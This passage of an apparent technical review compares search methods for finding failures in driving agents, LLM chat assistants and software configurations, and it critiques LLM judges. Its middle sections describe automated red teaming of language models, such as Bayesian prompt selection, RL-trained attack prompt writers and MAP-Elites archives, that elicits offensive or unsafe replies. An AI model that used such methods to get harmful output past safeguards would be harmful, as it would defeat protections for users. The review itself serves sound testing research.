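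For the other agents, the comparison covered every number of clusters from 2 to 40. With ranking, DreamTest covered the most kinds of failure at almost every setting on both the parking agent and the humanoid. It also did best on both with the genetic algorithm. With hill climbing, it had a large lead over the classifier on the parking agent, but the two were close on the humanoid. These comparisons are a useful check because many of the humanoid's new failures could have been nearly identical to old ones. A failure counted as new if any input differed from the logged ones in the fourth decimal place.

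With 50 tests on the parking agent, random search found an average of 0.5 new failures, MDPFuzz found 0.5, and MDPFuzz without its density model found 0.7. All three averaged at most four on the humanoid and fewer than one on DonkeyCar. The DonkeyCar figure for random search is surprisingly low. When the experimenters re-ran roads from the training log with the finished agent, it failed on 12.8% of them, which would give about six failures in 50 tests. The random generator may have produced easier roads than those in the log, so DreamTest's advantage on DonkeyCar could be much smaller than it appears.

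DreamTest needed a median of 1.5 to 12.5 real simulations to find its first failure, depending on the agent and the search. Those counts exclude the 5,099 to 12,000 runs in the training log. A developer who has just trained the agent already has the log, but an outside tester would have to collect similar data first. The log's labels can also be out of date, because the agent kept learning after they were recorded. When Xu and colleagues re-ran recorded failures of the parking agent, the finished agent passed about 60% of them.

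Training one world model took 20 minutes to an hour, and an ensemble takes ten times as much computation. The search can take far longer. On DonkeyCar, hill climbing ran for 30 to 40 hours because it kept generating invalid roads, while ranking finished in under half an hour, including the 50 simulations.

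## Searching for failures of language models

A search over prompts needs a way to make small changes to text, which has no obvious equivalent of moving a car two metres to the left. There is also no simple rule for deciding whether a chatbot's reply is acceptable, so testers usually use a second language model as the oracle, and it makes mistakes. Researchers have adapted most of the methods covered so far to language models, with budgets from 100 queries to more than 36,000 per search.

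### Prompts as lists of features

In *STELLAR*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) tested chat applications with NSGA-II, the genetic algorithm that ranks tests on several scores at once. One application was a BMW assistant that finds restaurants and other places for drivers.

The search changes a list of features, and a language model turns the list into text. Content features include the type of venue, the cuisine and the minimum rating. Style features include politeness and slang. Perturbation features add the flaws that speech recognition produces, such as missing words. The navigation tests had 13 features with 11.7 million combinations. After a random first population of 20, each round works like this:

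1. Cross two parents by exchanging values. A request for an Italian restaurant rated 4 and one for a German bar rated 5 can become a German restaurant rated 4 and an Italian bar rated 5.
2. Mutate the children, changing about one feature each on average.
3. Remove contradictions, such as a cuisine for a car repair shop.
4. Have a language model write a request of up to 12 words that fits the features.
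5. Send the request to the application, score the reply and let NSGA-II choose the survivors.

The program stores every value as a number but treats ordered and unordered features differently. Ratings have an order, so a child can sensibly get a rating between those of its parents. For unordered features such as venue type, the child takes one parent's value, because an average would be meaningless. If hospital is 0, bar is 1 and restaurant is 2, for example, averaging a hospital and a restaurant would give a bar.

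Because this encoding makes every test a single request, the search cannot find faults that appear only later in a conversation. The writing step also adds noise. Two experts reviewed 50 generated navigation requests and judged 93.5% valid on average, so about one test in 15 may be invalid.

### When a language model is the judge

STELLAR gives the navigation assistant two scores. The first measures how well the venues it returns match the venue requested. For the second, GPT-4o-mini grades the reply on relevance, directness and whether it offers a next step, with weights of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. A test fails if either score is below 0.75. If the three possible grades for each criterion count as 1, 0.5 and 0, a relevant but long-winded reply that offers a next step scores 0.55 + 0.15 = 0.70, so it fails even if the restaurant is right. Ten people from BMW graded sample replies, and they agreed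 least about directness.

The judge reached an F1 score of 0.71 on the navigation replies and 0.79 on 1,000 safety examples. F1 combines the share of flagged replies that are failures with the share of failures that the judge flags, and a perfect judge scores 1. The navigation score is based on only 30 sample exchanges, so it is a rough estimate.

How much such errors distort a failure count depends on how common failures are. Written for failures, the formula in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) is

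p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀),

where θ is the true failure rate and p is the rate that the judge reports. The sensitivity q₁ is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and the specificity q₀ is the share of good replies that it passes.

Suppose a judge flags 90% of real failures and 5% of good replies. In 900 tests, random testing produces 45 real failures. The judge flags about 41 of them and about 43 good replies, so more than half of the roughly 83 reported failures are false. In the same number of tests, a guided search produces 180 real failures, and the judge reports 198 failures, 36 of them false. The guided search produces four times as many real failures as random testing, but the judge reports only 2.4 times as many.

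With q₁ and q₀ known, the tester can solve for the true rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₁ + q₀ − 1).

For the random tests, this gives (0.0925 − 0.05)/0.85 = 5%, which is the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating q₁ and q₀ from a human-labelled sample. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within their permitted boundaries, uses the same correction because its judge flags too many violations.

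The correction can go wrong after a guided search. A search for low scores tends to find both bad replies and good replies that the judge wrongly scores low. If the judge wrongly flags 15% of the good replies that the search produces, the number of reported failures rises from 198 to 270. The correction, which still assumes 5%, then puts the true failure rate at 29% instead of 20%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) similarly warns about judges that make more errors on high-risk items. The labelled sample should therefore come from the search's own tests.

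Asking the same judge several times improves accuracy less than asking several independent judges, because the repeated votes tend to share the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated votes from Qwen3 judges on one benchmark. At that level, a majority vote is hardly more accurate than a single vote. If the errors were independent, three judges that are each right 80% of the time would be right about 90% of the time by majority vote.

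### Failures found in two hours

In its first study, STELLAR found 2.5 times as many failures on average as the methods it was compared with. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) then tried to make the failures more varied. Their new version, STELLAR-D, also scores tests by their distance from an archive, here of earlier failures, and replaces some of the worst tests with random ones. These two components had closed about half of NSGA-II's gap to random search in the parking and digit experiments. A variant, STELLAR-DS, draws several random candidates for each replacement and takes the one furthest from the archive.

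To measure distance, the program uses a small language model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

Sorokin and colleagues tested five systems: standalone language models, which received unsafe requests, and an open-source and a BMW version of both a navigation assistant and a car-control assistant. Varying the language model gave 18 configurations. Each method ran six two-hour searches per configuration. They report more than a million tests in total, but the comparison's 576 searches, at an average of about 900 tests each, account for only about 520,000, so the total probably includes trial runs or repeats.

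The three unguided methods were random testing, combinatorial testing and ASTRAL, an earlier tool for safety tests. Combinatorial testing covers combinations of four feature values, and ASTRAL works through combinations of a smaller set of features.

The table gives the average number of failures found per search, followed by coverage, the share of the known kinds of failure that the search found. Both are averages over the language models tested.

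| Method | Safety | Navigation, open-source | Navigation, BMW | Car control, open-source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77, 65% | 50, 82% | 125, 94% | 25, 54% |
| Combinatorial | 83, 61% | 48, 85% | 122, 94% | 57, 28% |
| ASTRAL | 82, 48% | not run | not run | not run |
| STELLAR | 207, 50% | 136, 75% | 196, 94% | 90, 47% |
| STELLAR-D | 115, 60% | 89, 84% | 143, 98% | 56, 47% |
| STELLAR-DS | 120, 58% | 91, 86% | 147, 99% | 50, 50% |

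STELLAR found the most failures on all four systems, and the diversified versions found between a quarter and almost half fewer. Sorokin and colleagues describe this difference as not statistically significant on the safety tests, which is hard to reconcile with their averages for DeepSeek-V2-16B, where STELLAR found 412 ± 50 failures and STELLAR-D found 230 ± 11.

The methods hardly differed on the fifth system, BMW's car-control prototype. Random testing found 144 failures, the two diversified searches found 149 and 147, and every method covered 95% or 96% of the kinds of failure.

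Across all five systems, random testing and STELLAR-DS both averaged 78% coverage, against 72% for STELLAR. Diversified search had higher coverage than random testing on navigation, but lower on safety and open-source car control. ASTRAL's coverage may be low because it could vary fewer features than the other methods.

Random testing was enough to find failures in all of these systems. It found the fewest, about 16 per search, in the open-source car-control assistant that used DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If each search ran the average 900 tests, that is one failure in every 57 tests. On the safety tests, its lowest counts were about 21, for GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Judge error matters most when counts are this low. A judge that wrongly flagged 2% of good replies would report 18 failures in 900 tests of a flawless model.

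Another weakness of the safety tests is that GPT-4o-mini both supplied the score that guided the search and gave the final verdict on each test, so the search could get credit for failures that GPT-4o-mini had misjudged. A second judge from another company would have been a useful check.

### How clusters of failures are counted

To count kinds of failure, Sorokin and colleagues pooled the failures from all the methods and computed an embedding of each request and reply. They then clustered the failures, starting with each one in its own group and repeatedly merging the most similar groups. They chose the number of groups with the silhouette score, which is high when failures are close to others in their own group and far from those in the nearest other group.

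A method could score well just by finding more failures, so they then compared samples of equal size. For example, if the least successful method found 21 failures in a configuration, they drew 21 at random from each method's failures and counted how many groups those failures belonged to. They repeated this 20 times.

Comparing samples of equal size measures how varied each method's failures are, but it can understate how many kinds a tester would see. Suppose there are ten kinds of failure and a guided search finds 200 failures, 155 of one kind and five of each of the others. The search has found all ten kinds, but a sample of 20 of its failures would include fewer than five kinds on average, for a coverage of 47%. Random testing that found only 20 failures, of eight kinds, would get 80%.

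The first STELLAR study measured coverage over all the failures, which favours the method that finds the most. Random testing still covered more kinds of failure on four of the six models in the safety tests, for example 89% against STELLAR's 79% on DeepSeek-V3. On GPT-5-Chat, where failures were rarest, STELLAR was slightly ahead, with 98% against 96%. So random testing's advantage in coverage on safety doesn't depend on sampling the failures.

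Sorokin and colleagues also report how evenly the failures spread over the groups, using entropy scaled from 0 to 100. With four groups, ten failures in each would score 100, while 37 in one group and one in each of the others would score 25. Random testing and STELLAR-DS both averaged 89, and STELLAR averaged 85.

Groups of similar texts don't always match individual faults. If an assistant ignores the minimum rating for both bakeries and bars, the requests may end up in two groups. A BMW expert reviewed the groups from one version of the car-control prototype and merged them into six types of failure. The most common was ignoring part of a request, and another was confirming a change that the car had not made. Even these types are hard to separate. The examples given for unrequested changes and for false confirmation contain the same reply from the assistant, and one request looks like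 a shortened copy of the other.

In the first study, an expert reviewed nine types of failure in BMW's navigation assistant. Two were new to him: misreading a venue after a garbled request, and showing the driver technical information. STELLAR found 83% of the failures of the first type and 60% of the second, and random and combinatorial testing found the rest. A tester without STELLAR would therefore have seen both types, although Sorokin and colleagues take them as evidence that STELLAR finds failures that simpler methods miss.

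### Bayesian red teaming and its successors

Red teaming means searching for prompts that produce harmful output. In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) did this with a Gaussian-process surrogate, which uses a prompt's embedding to predict the offensiveness score a classifier will give the exchange. They chose prompts from a fixed pool of 63,000 to a million instead of searching all possible text.

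The search then maximises

predicted offensiveness − λ × Self-BLEU.

Self-BLEU measures how many short word sequences the successful prompts share, so a varied set has a low value. The program can calculate this term exactly without querying the model, and it adjusts the weight λ as the search proceeds. It next chooses the prompt with the largest expected improvement in the whole expression. Another version may also replace a few words of the chosen prompt.

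The main target was BlenderBot-3B, a chatbot now far out of date, and the budget was 20,000 queries. The table shows the share of queries that produced an offensive exchange. The sorted method has no surrogate and instead scores every prompt in the pool with the classifier, then sends the 20,000 most offensive to the chatbot. In the methods in the last two columns, the surrogate also receives these scores.

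| Source of prompts | Pool size | Random | Sorted | Surrogate | Surrogate with prompt scores | The same, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by BLOOM | 1,000,000 | 0.8% | 7.8% | 10.3% | 12.4% | 41.2% |
| Written by OPT-66B | 500,000 | 4.2% | 41.5% | 11.4% | 52.5% | 72.3% |
| ConvAI2 | 116,000 | 1.1% | 4.8% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 45.0% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 63,000 | 2.8% | 6.5% | 7.0% | 7.2% | 40.2% |
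| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 63,000 | 25.2% | 57.2% | 50.2% | 57.5% | 66.4% |

The surrogate beat random choice on every pool, and its successful prompts were slightly more varied. With 5,000 queries against Friend chat, a GPT-3.5 chatbot, it raised the share of successful prompts from 10.7% to 40.4%. But simple sorting did better than the basic surrogate on three of the five pools, and on the last three pools it nearly matched the surrogate given the same scores.

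One reason is that the smaller pools were running out of successful prompts. If 1.1% of the ConvAI2 prompts succeed, the pool holds about 1,280 successful prompts, and both methods found about 960 of them. No search could do much better without changing the prompts, which explains why editing helps so much there.

Another reason is that the classifier scored the prompt and the reply together, so an offensive prompt could raise the score even if the reply was harmless. When Lee and colleagues allowed only prompts that the classifier considered safe, the best method's share fell from 41.2% to 15.6% on the BLOOM pool and from 45.0% to 21.2% on ConvAI2. The shares for random choice were 0.6% and 0.8%, so the search still had a large advantage.

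*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reduced the budget to 100 queries. Its Gaussian process learns beforehand from other models' results, since models tend to fail on related questions. The search then picks the inputs with the most uncertain predictions among those predicted to cause failures. Suppose three questions have predicted failure scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, with uncertainties of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5 and no allowance for uncertainty, the first two qualify, and the search picks the second because its uncertainty is higher.

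A language model then reads the selected questions and writes a harder one. Without further guidance, it tends to write questions similar to those it has read, such as another puzzle about counting apples. ProEval therefore chooses the topic separately, using a rule that favours topics where failures have been common or few tests have been run.

Huang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics and everyday reasoning, with ten runs per method. They report that their method had a failure rate two to five times that of other methods in which a language model writes the questions, and that the failures it found were more varied. The count of 100 queries does not include the results from other models. A company that runs the same benchmarks on every new model already has these results, but an outside tester may have to pay for them.

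Spreading tests over topics also uses part of the budget. Trying each of 20 topics once takes a fifth of 100 queries. *Red-Bandit* (2025), which uses a similar rule to choose between specialised prompt writers, did better than its main competing method only when the budget left enough queries for exploration.

### Training a model to write prompts

Another approach is to use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write the prompts. The model's policy assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a policy-gradient update makes the words in prompts that cause failures more likely.

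Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how this affects the variety of prompts. For each of 96 goals, the writer, Qwen2.5-14B, produced 16 prompts for the target, Phi-4-mini, and a judge scored each prompt 1 for success or 0 for failure. The program then subtracted the group's average from each score and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of the 16 prompts succeed, each of those gets about +2.6 and the others get about −0.4. If all 16 get the same result, the writer learns nothing from that group.

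Such training narrows the range of prompts because it rewards only success. Suppose one prompt succeeds 50% of the time and another, which exposes a different fault, succeeds 40% of the time. If the model that writes the prompts uses the first with probability x and the second otherwise, its average reward is 0.5x + 0.4(1 − x), which is highest at x = 1. The second prompt therefore disappears, although it works almost as well. In practice, chance makes this worse, because prompts that happen to succeed early are used more often and so get more opportunities to succeed again.

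Tava ran the training three times, with 36,864 prompts per run. By the end, the writer's first prompt for a goal succeeded 58% to 85% of the time, up from at most 4%. The average distance between prompts for the same goal had fallen by 37% to 39%. One family of prompts made up 14% of the successes in the first three updates and 63% in the last three.

After eight of the 24 updates, one run was succeeding with 42% of its first prompts and was still slightly more varied than at the start, losing variety only later. Stopping early might keep much of the benefit, although the other two runs had already lost 16% and 21% of their variety by then.

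Part of the measured loss comes from longer prompts, which have more similar embeddings. Among prompts of similar length, the loss was 28% to 32%. Tava also trained the target to resist the writer throughout and did no comparison run against a fixed target, so the experiment can't show how much this training contributed.

A tester who wants only a first failure doesn't need this training, because about one in 24 prompts in the first few rounds succeeded.

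*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) instead trains the writer to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. The two prompts in the example would then appear 56% and 44% of the time.

A more common remedy is a novelty reward, which gives the writer a bonus for a prompt's distance from its earlier prompts. Suppose a success earns 1 and the bonus is half the distance. Another copy of a successful prompt then earns 1, while a success at a distance of 0.6 earns 1.3. A useless prompt at the same distance still earns 0.3, so a large bonus draws the writer towards strange prompts that don't reveal failures, much as novelty scores led NSGA-II to use tests on safe inputs.

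*PIPETTE* (2026) found that a writer can also earn the diversity bonus by rewording a few strategies, and that coverage of unseen strategies stopped growing during training. PIPETTE keeps a dictionary of the strategies already used and rewards prompts that the dictionary describes badly.

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had earlier used a language model to list many different goals, and reinforcement learning to train the prompt-writing model to pursue whichever goal it was given. Copying a prompt that works for one goal gets no reward on another. They found the resulting prompts highly effective and considerably more varied than those of earlier methods. However, the prompts can only be as varied as the goals on the list.

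### Archives with one test per cell

Quality-diversity methods build the variety into the record of results. The best known, MAP-Elites, divides the possible tests into cells and keeps only the best test in each. For the navigation assistant, five types of venue and five levels of politeness would make 25 cells. *DéjàQ* (2026), which uses the method to write training problems, describes the steps:

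1. Put some initial tests into their cells.
2. Pick a test from the archive and mutate it.
3. Run the new test and find its cell.
4. Keep it if the cell is empty or if it beats the test already there.

A rude request for a bar competes only with other rude requests for bars. Even if it gets a terrible reply, it can't replace a polite request for a hospital whose reply is only slightly bad, so later mutations can start from either request.

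*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) applied MAP-Elites to red teaming. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) gives each cell a readable label, so developers can see what kind of weakness it holds.

*Diverse Prompts* (2025) compared MAP-Elites with random search for finding prompts that help a model answer correctly, rather than prompts that make it fail. MAP-Elites filled over 60% of the cells with good prompts in 21 of 28 runs, and random search did so in six. This suggests that MAP-Elites can reach many cells, but small changes may lead to good prompts more easily than to failures.

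A full archive shows only that the search has reached every cell its designer defined. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) makes this point about its own grid of 25 cells, which sorts misleading edits to a written solution by type and size. The search can fill every cell and still miss a failure that depends on anything else. Random search over the same features can miss these failures too, but it doesn't produce a full grid that could be mistaken for proof of coverage.

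Archives are also unusually sensitive to judge error. *Manifold of Failure* (2026), which gave MAP-Elites and four other methods 15,000 queries each, counts the cells that contain a sufficiently bad reply, so a single false alarm is enough to make a cell count. If 50 tests land in a cell where the system always behaves well, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of good replies, the chance of at least one false failure is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. More tests raise this chance, because the archive keeps the most extreme score in each cell.

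Dong and colleagues describe versions of these methods made for noisy scores. Rerunning each stored test would catch replies that were bad only by chance, but the same judge may well repeat its own mistakes. A person has to read the replies to catch those mistakes, and with 25 cells that means reading only 25 replies.

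## Twenty optimisers compared at four budgets

*Which Optimizer, At What Budget?* (Ganguly and Menzies, 2026) compares 20 search algorithms on 106 software-engineering tasks, with budgets of 30, 50, 100 and 200 tests and 20 repetitions of every combination. The experiments took about 14,000 hours of processor time. Each task was to find the best configuration of a system, such as the settings that make a database fastest, so the results don't show how well any algorithm finds failures. They are still relevant because tuning a system and finding its failures both require reaching a low score in few tests, and none of the failure-finding experiments in the earlier sections compares nearly so many methods at equal budgets.

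The tasks come from MOOT, a public collection of tables in which each row lists the settings of one configuration and how well it performed. Most tasks have several goals. To get a single score, Ganguly and Menzies rescale each goal so that 0 is the best value and 1 the worst, then square the values, average them and take the square root. Values of 0.3 and 0.4, for example, give a score of 0.35. Some algorithms propose settings that are not in the table, so the scores come from a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees fitted to the table.

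### What carries over to testing

Tuning usually has an easier target than testing. An earlier study, *How Low Can You Go?* (Ganguly and Menzies, 2025), considers an engineer who would accept any configuration among the best 5%. Random search has a 95% chance of finding one within 59 tests. For a failure region that fills 0.5% of the input space, it needs 598 tests to have the same chance. Ganguly and Menzies advise against using their simple methods for safety-critical work.

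The tournament doesn't measure coverage either, because it scores each algorithm only on the best configuration it found. Another difference is that the random forest averages over similar rows, so it gives a configuration with an extreme result too mild a score, and it could hide a small failure region in the same way. Only two of the 106 tasks concern software testing.

Ganguly and Menzies left out reinforcement learning because it needs thousands of steps to learn, and optimisers based on language models because they would have used too much computation. They also did not include ordinary Gaussian-process search. The tournament's only surrogate methods are the tree-structured Parzen estimator and SMAC.

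### The tree-structured Parzen estimator

A Gaussian process takes an input and predicts its score. The tree-structured Parzen estimator, which James Bergstra and colleagues published in 2011, works in the opposite direction and estimates which inputs are typical of good scores. Watanabe (2023), in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, describes the steps:

1. Run some random tests, for example ten.
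2. Sort all the tests so far by score. Put the best share, γ, into a good group and the others into an ordinary group.
3. Estimate the density of each group, which is high where the group has many tests. Call the good density l(x) and the ordinary density g(x).
4. Draw several candidates from the good density and run the one with the highest ratio l(x)/g(x). Go back to step 2.

Suppose a tester has run 20 tests of a car approaching a pedestrian, and γ is 25%. The five tests with the smallest gaps count as good and the other 15 as ordinary. One of the inputs is where the pedestrian steps out.

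| Place | Good tests | Ordinary tests | Good density | Ordinary density | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind a bus | 3 | 3 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 2.67 |
| Behind a parked car | 1 | 5 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Open pavement | 1 | 7 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Each density includes one imaginary test, called the prior, which is split evenly among the three places. The good density for the bus is therefore (3 + ⅓)/6 = 0.56. The prior prevents a place with no good tests from being ruled out permanently. Newer versions also shift a little of each real test's weight to the other places.

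The ratio determines the chance that a new test would beat the boundary between the groups, which is

γl/(γl + (1 − γ)g).

This is 47% for the bus, 18% for the parked car and 14% for the open pavement, so the search is likely to test the bus next. For an input that is a number, such as speed, the method puts a small bell-shaped curve around each past value and adds the curves up to get what statisticians call a Parzen estimator.

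This ratio ranks candidates in the same order as probability of improvement, the rule that favoured a small, safe gain in the Gaussian-process example. The search therefore tends to stay near its best results. A smaller good group makes it explore more, because a few poor results nearby can then cancel a peak in the good density. In one of Watanabe's illustrations, a search without the prior never left the first low-scoring area it found.

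The good group can include tests from several failure regions, which should help coverage. But if the score also rewards impact speed, enough fast collisions can push a slow one into the ordinary group, much as they can push it out of NSGA-II's population. The slow collision then counts against testing its own region, even though it was a failure.

### Discrete and conditional inputs

A Gaussian process needs a distance between inputs, but there is no obvious distance between categories such as a bus and a parked car. Programs often handle this by giving each category its own column of zeros and ones. The Parzen estimator doesn't need a distance because it can count how often each category occurs.

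A conditional input exists only for some values of another input. The length of the vehicle hiding the pedestrian, for instance, is undefined when the pavement is open. *Application of Stochastic Control Algorithms for the Improvement of the Electron Injection* (2024) describes separate Gaussian processes for such inputs. The Parzen estimator can estimate the density of vehicle lengths from only the tests that had a vehicle. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) lists handling conditional inputs among the Parzen estimator's strengths.

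The simplest version estimates a separate density for each input and multiplies the results, which ignores interactions between inputs. If the good tests are either fast and close or slow and distant, this version rates tests that are fast and distant just as highly. *Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2020) therefore favours Gaussian processes when inputs interact strongly. Later versions estimate one joint density, and Watanabe found that this improved results on nearly every problem, though none of those problems had conditional inputs.

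With up to 200 tests, HEBO, an elaborate Gaussian-process method, generally beat Watanabe's tuned Parzen estimator except on problems with 30 inputs. On those problems, HEBO took 2.5 hours to choose 200 tests, or 45 seconds per test, which is acceptable only when the tests are slow. TuRBO, the trust-region method from the section on Gaussian processes, did well on mathematical functions but poorly on categories.

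None of the failure-finding experiments in the earlier sections used the Parzen estimator, so its value to testers has to be judged from tuning.

### SMAC, FLASH, EZR and differential evolution

SMAC fits a random forest to past tests and chooses the next one by expected improvement. Decision trees split the data by questions such as whether the pedestrian is behind a bus, so they handle categories and sudden jumps in the score. FLASH fits a single decision tree and tests the candidate with the best predicted score, ignoring uncertainty.

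EZR is simpler still. It starts with four random tests and picks later tests from a list of candidates. After N tests, it treats the best √N as good, so four of the first 16 count as good. It then searches a small random sample of untested candidates for one closer to the typical good test than to the typical test among the rest. If it finds none, it picks at random. *Minimal Data, Maximum Clarity* (2025) compared EZR with five regression models that learned from all the available training data. On one table of 1,344 configurations, EZR scored 92 with 60 tests, and the five models scored between 91 and 93.

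For coverage, EZR has the same weakness as BEACON, because the typical good test may lie between two failure regions.

Differential evolution keeps a population, like a genetic algorithm, but makes new inputs from the differences between members. For each parent, it picks three other members and adds 0.8 times the difference between two of them to the third. If their speeds are 50, 40 and 30, the new speed is 50 + 0.8 × (40 − 30) = 58. The child takes each value from this new point with a probability of about 0.9, and otherwise from the parent. The child replaces the parent only if it scores better.

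The steps are long while the population is spread out and get shorter as it contracts. With the tournament's population of ten, a budget of 30 allows only two rounds after the random start, and a budget of 200 allows 19. Because each child competes only with its own parent, a fast collision doesn't automatically displace a slow one elsewhere in the population. This might help coverage, but we can't tell from the tournament whether it does.

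### The winners at each budget

Ganguly and Menzies arranged the algorithms in a knockout tournament, in which similar methods met first.

| Stage | 30 tests | 50 tests | 100 tests | 200 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods that follow one input | Tabu search | Tabu search | Tabu search | Tabu search |
| Population methods | Particle swarm | Particle swarm | Differential evolution | Differential evolution |
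| Surrogate methods | SMAC | SMAC | SMAC | SMAC |
| Sampling methods | EZR | EZR | EZR | EZR |
| Methods for several scores | NSGA-II | NSGA-II | SPEA2 | SPEA2 |
| Overall winner | EZR | EZR | Differential evolution | Differential evolution |
| Share of the gap closed | 31% | 42% | 52% | 75% |

Simulated annealing never won its group. Tabu search, a local search that avoids recently visited inputs, won it instead. Particle swarms reached the single-score final against EZR at 30 and 50 tests. The Parzen estimator lost to SMAC at every budget.

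These positions are less decisive than they look, because most matches ended in a statistical tie. SMAC may also have had a small advantage over the Parzen estimator. Its own surrogate is a random forest, so it may fit the errors in the random forest that every method faces unusually well. Ganguly and Menzies argue that these errors can't change the ranking because the forest is the same for every method, but the errors could still favour SMAC if it fits them better.

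The last row shows how much of the gap between random search and the best known configuration the winner closed, as a median. The paper's formula gives random search the same budget as the winner, but the introduction describes the baseline as a single random guess, which would make the gains much less impressive.

Random search did remarkably well in the 2025 study, which used an overlapping set of tasks. In the next table, an average configuration scores 0 and the best one scores 100.

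| Tests | 12 | 24 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EZR | 65 | 74 | 82 | 88 | 90 |
| Random search | 64 | 73 | 78 | 83 | 87 |
| SMAC | 61 | 70 | 79 | 85 | 86 |
| Parzen estimator | 63 | 67 | 77 | 81 | 82 |
| DEHB | 43 | 53 | 59 | 60 | 68 |

EZR's largest lead over random search is five points, and the Parzen estimator is behind random search at every budget. DEHB, which came last, combines differential evolution with quick, partial tests that eliminate poor candidates. In the later paper, Ganguly and Menzies exclude DEHB because their tables contain no partial tests. That probably explains why differential evolution does so badly in one study and wins the other.

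EZR and random search also have an advantage in tables like these because they choose from configurations that somebody has measured, while the other methods can waste tests on odd combinations. A tester who draws inputs evenly from the whole space would lose that advantage.

### Choosing a method in advance

The best optimiser at 30 tests differed from the best at 200 on half of the tasks, and the best optimiser changed at least once across the four budgets on 58% of tasks. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since methods that perform almost equally well can swap ranks. Elsewhere, Ganguly and Menzies report a stricter comparison, in which a method chosen at one budget was significantly worse than the best methods at another on up to 50% of tasks.

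They offer a guide to choosing a method based on the budget, the number of goals and the type of inputs. For one goal and a small numerical input space, they recommend EZR at every budget. At 200 tests, differential evolution was the overall winner, but they recommend it for only one of the six types of task and SMAC for three. An overall winner can therefore be the wrong choice for most types of task.

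The guide tied with or beat the tournament's choice 74% of the time on tasks that weren't used to build it. Ganguly and Menzies contrast this with 44% for a classifier that predicts the winning family of methods from measurements of 100 configurations. The comparison is unfair to the classifier because it had to name the right family, while the guide only had to tie, which is much easier when most methods tie.

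The 2025 study also proposes a way to tell when simple methods such as EZR will work. The idea is that software configurations fall into a few clumps, so a few dozen tests can sample every clump. A program sorts the table's rows into buckets, then divides the number of filled buckets by the number of rows. If the result is below 0.05, 50 tests should be enough. If it is 0.2 or above, the study recommends a more sophisticated method or more tests.

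However, the program counts a bucket as filled only if it holds at least twice as many inputs as there are dimensions, and it always uses at least three dimensions. Every filled bucket holds at least six inputs, so the result can't exceed one-sixth and never reaches 0.2. The check is therefore unreliable, and can make evenly spread inputs look strongly clumped. If 10,000 random inputs fall into 4,096 buckets in four dimensions, only about 15 buckets will hold the required eight inputs, which gives a result of 0.0015.

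### How far behind NSGA-II was

On the 81 tasks with several goals, Ganguly and Menzies compared methods that use one combined score with methods that search for the Pareto front. With 200 tests, the median score was 0.16 for differential evolution, 0.18 for EZR and 0.22 for NSGA-II. NSGA-II needed about five times EZR's budget to match it, reaching 0.18 with 1,000 tests. Their results table doesn't support the abstract's claim that other algorithms match NSGA-II with a twentieth of the evaluations.

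A combined score favours the methods that optimise it, so Ganguly and Menzies also measured the average distance from the best known Pareto front to the nearest result each method had found. With 200 tests, this distance was 0.12 for EZR, 0.13 for differential evolution and 0.16 for NSGA-II. With 1,000 tests, NSGA-II matched EZR at 0.10. Even a tester who wants the Pareto front may therefore do better by optimising a single combined score when the budget is 200 tests.

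NSGA-II's slow search is a further problem to the one in the parking experiments, where the search ended up covering failures less well than random search.

### Do other comparisons agree?

In *When to Use Which?*, Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested eight optimisers on 22 configurable systems, with 30 repetitions and budgets of up to 10,000 tests. They counted an optimiser as best on a system if no other was significantly better, so several could tie for best.

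FLASH, which the tournament didn't include, was best on at least 19 of the 22 systems at every budget up to 500 tests. SMAC was best on 14 to 18, and the Parzen estimator was best on more systems as the budget grew, with a peak of 18. The genetic algorithm started slowly but overtook most of the others after about 300 tests. Simulated annealing was best on only about six systems, while random search rose to eight.

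As in the tournament, methods that learn from past tests did well early and population methods caught up later. The population methods took longer to catch up here, partly because the genetic algorithm had a population of 50 and so completed only two generations in its first 100 tests. The comparison did not include differential evolution or EZR. It also can't confirm the tournament's ranking at 30 tests, because the surrogate methods used their first 30 tests for an initial sample.

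With thousands of tests, the optimisers perform almost equally well. The genetic algorithm was best on all 22 systems by 5,000 tests, and random search and annealing were best on 18 after 3,000. But seven of the systems have fewer than 5,000 possible configurations, so a search that never repeats a configuration can try them all.

Jiang and colleagues also examined why FLASH's greedy search works. Starting from every configuration, they changed one setting at a time for as long as the result improved, and recorded where each path ended. On most systems, many paths lead to good configurations. On the web server NGINX, many lead to poor ones that are three to eight settings away from the best. FLASH stayed stuck at these until about 800 tests, while SMAC and the Parzen estimator did better with 300 to 500. A greedy search would probably get stuck in the same way if misleading scores surrounded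 a small failure region.

The graphics program BATIK has 11 settings, the same as NGINX, and a similar number of configurations, yet FLASH did well on it at every budget. The tournament's guide relies on the size and type of the input space, which evidently leave out much of what makes a problem hard.

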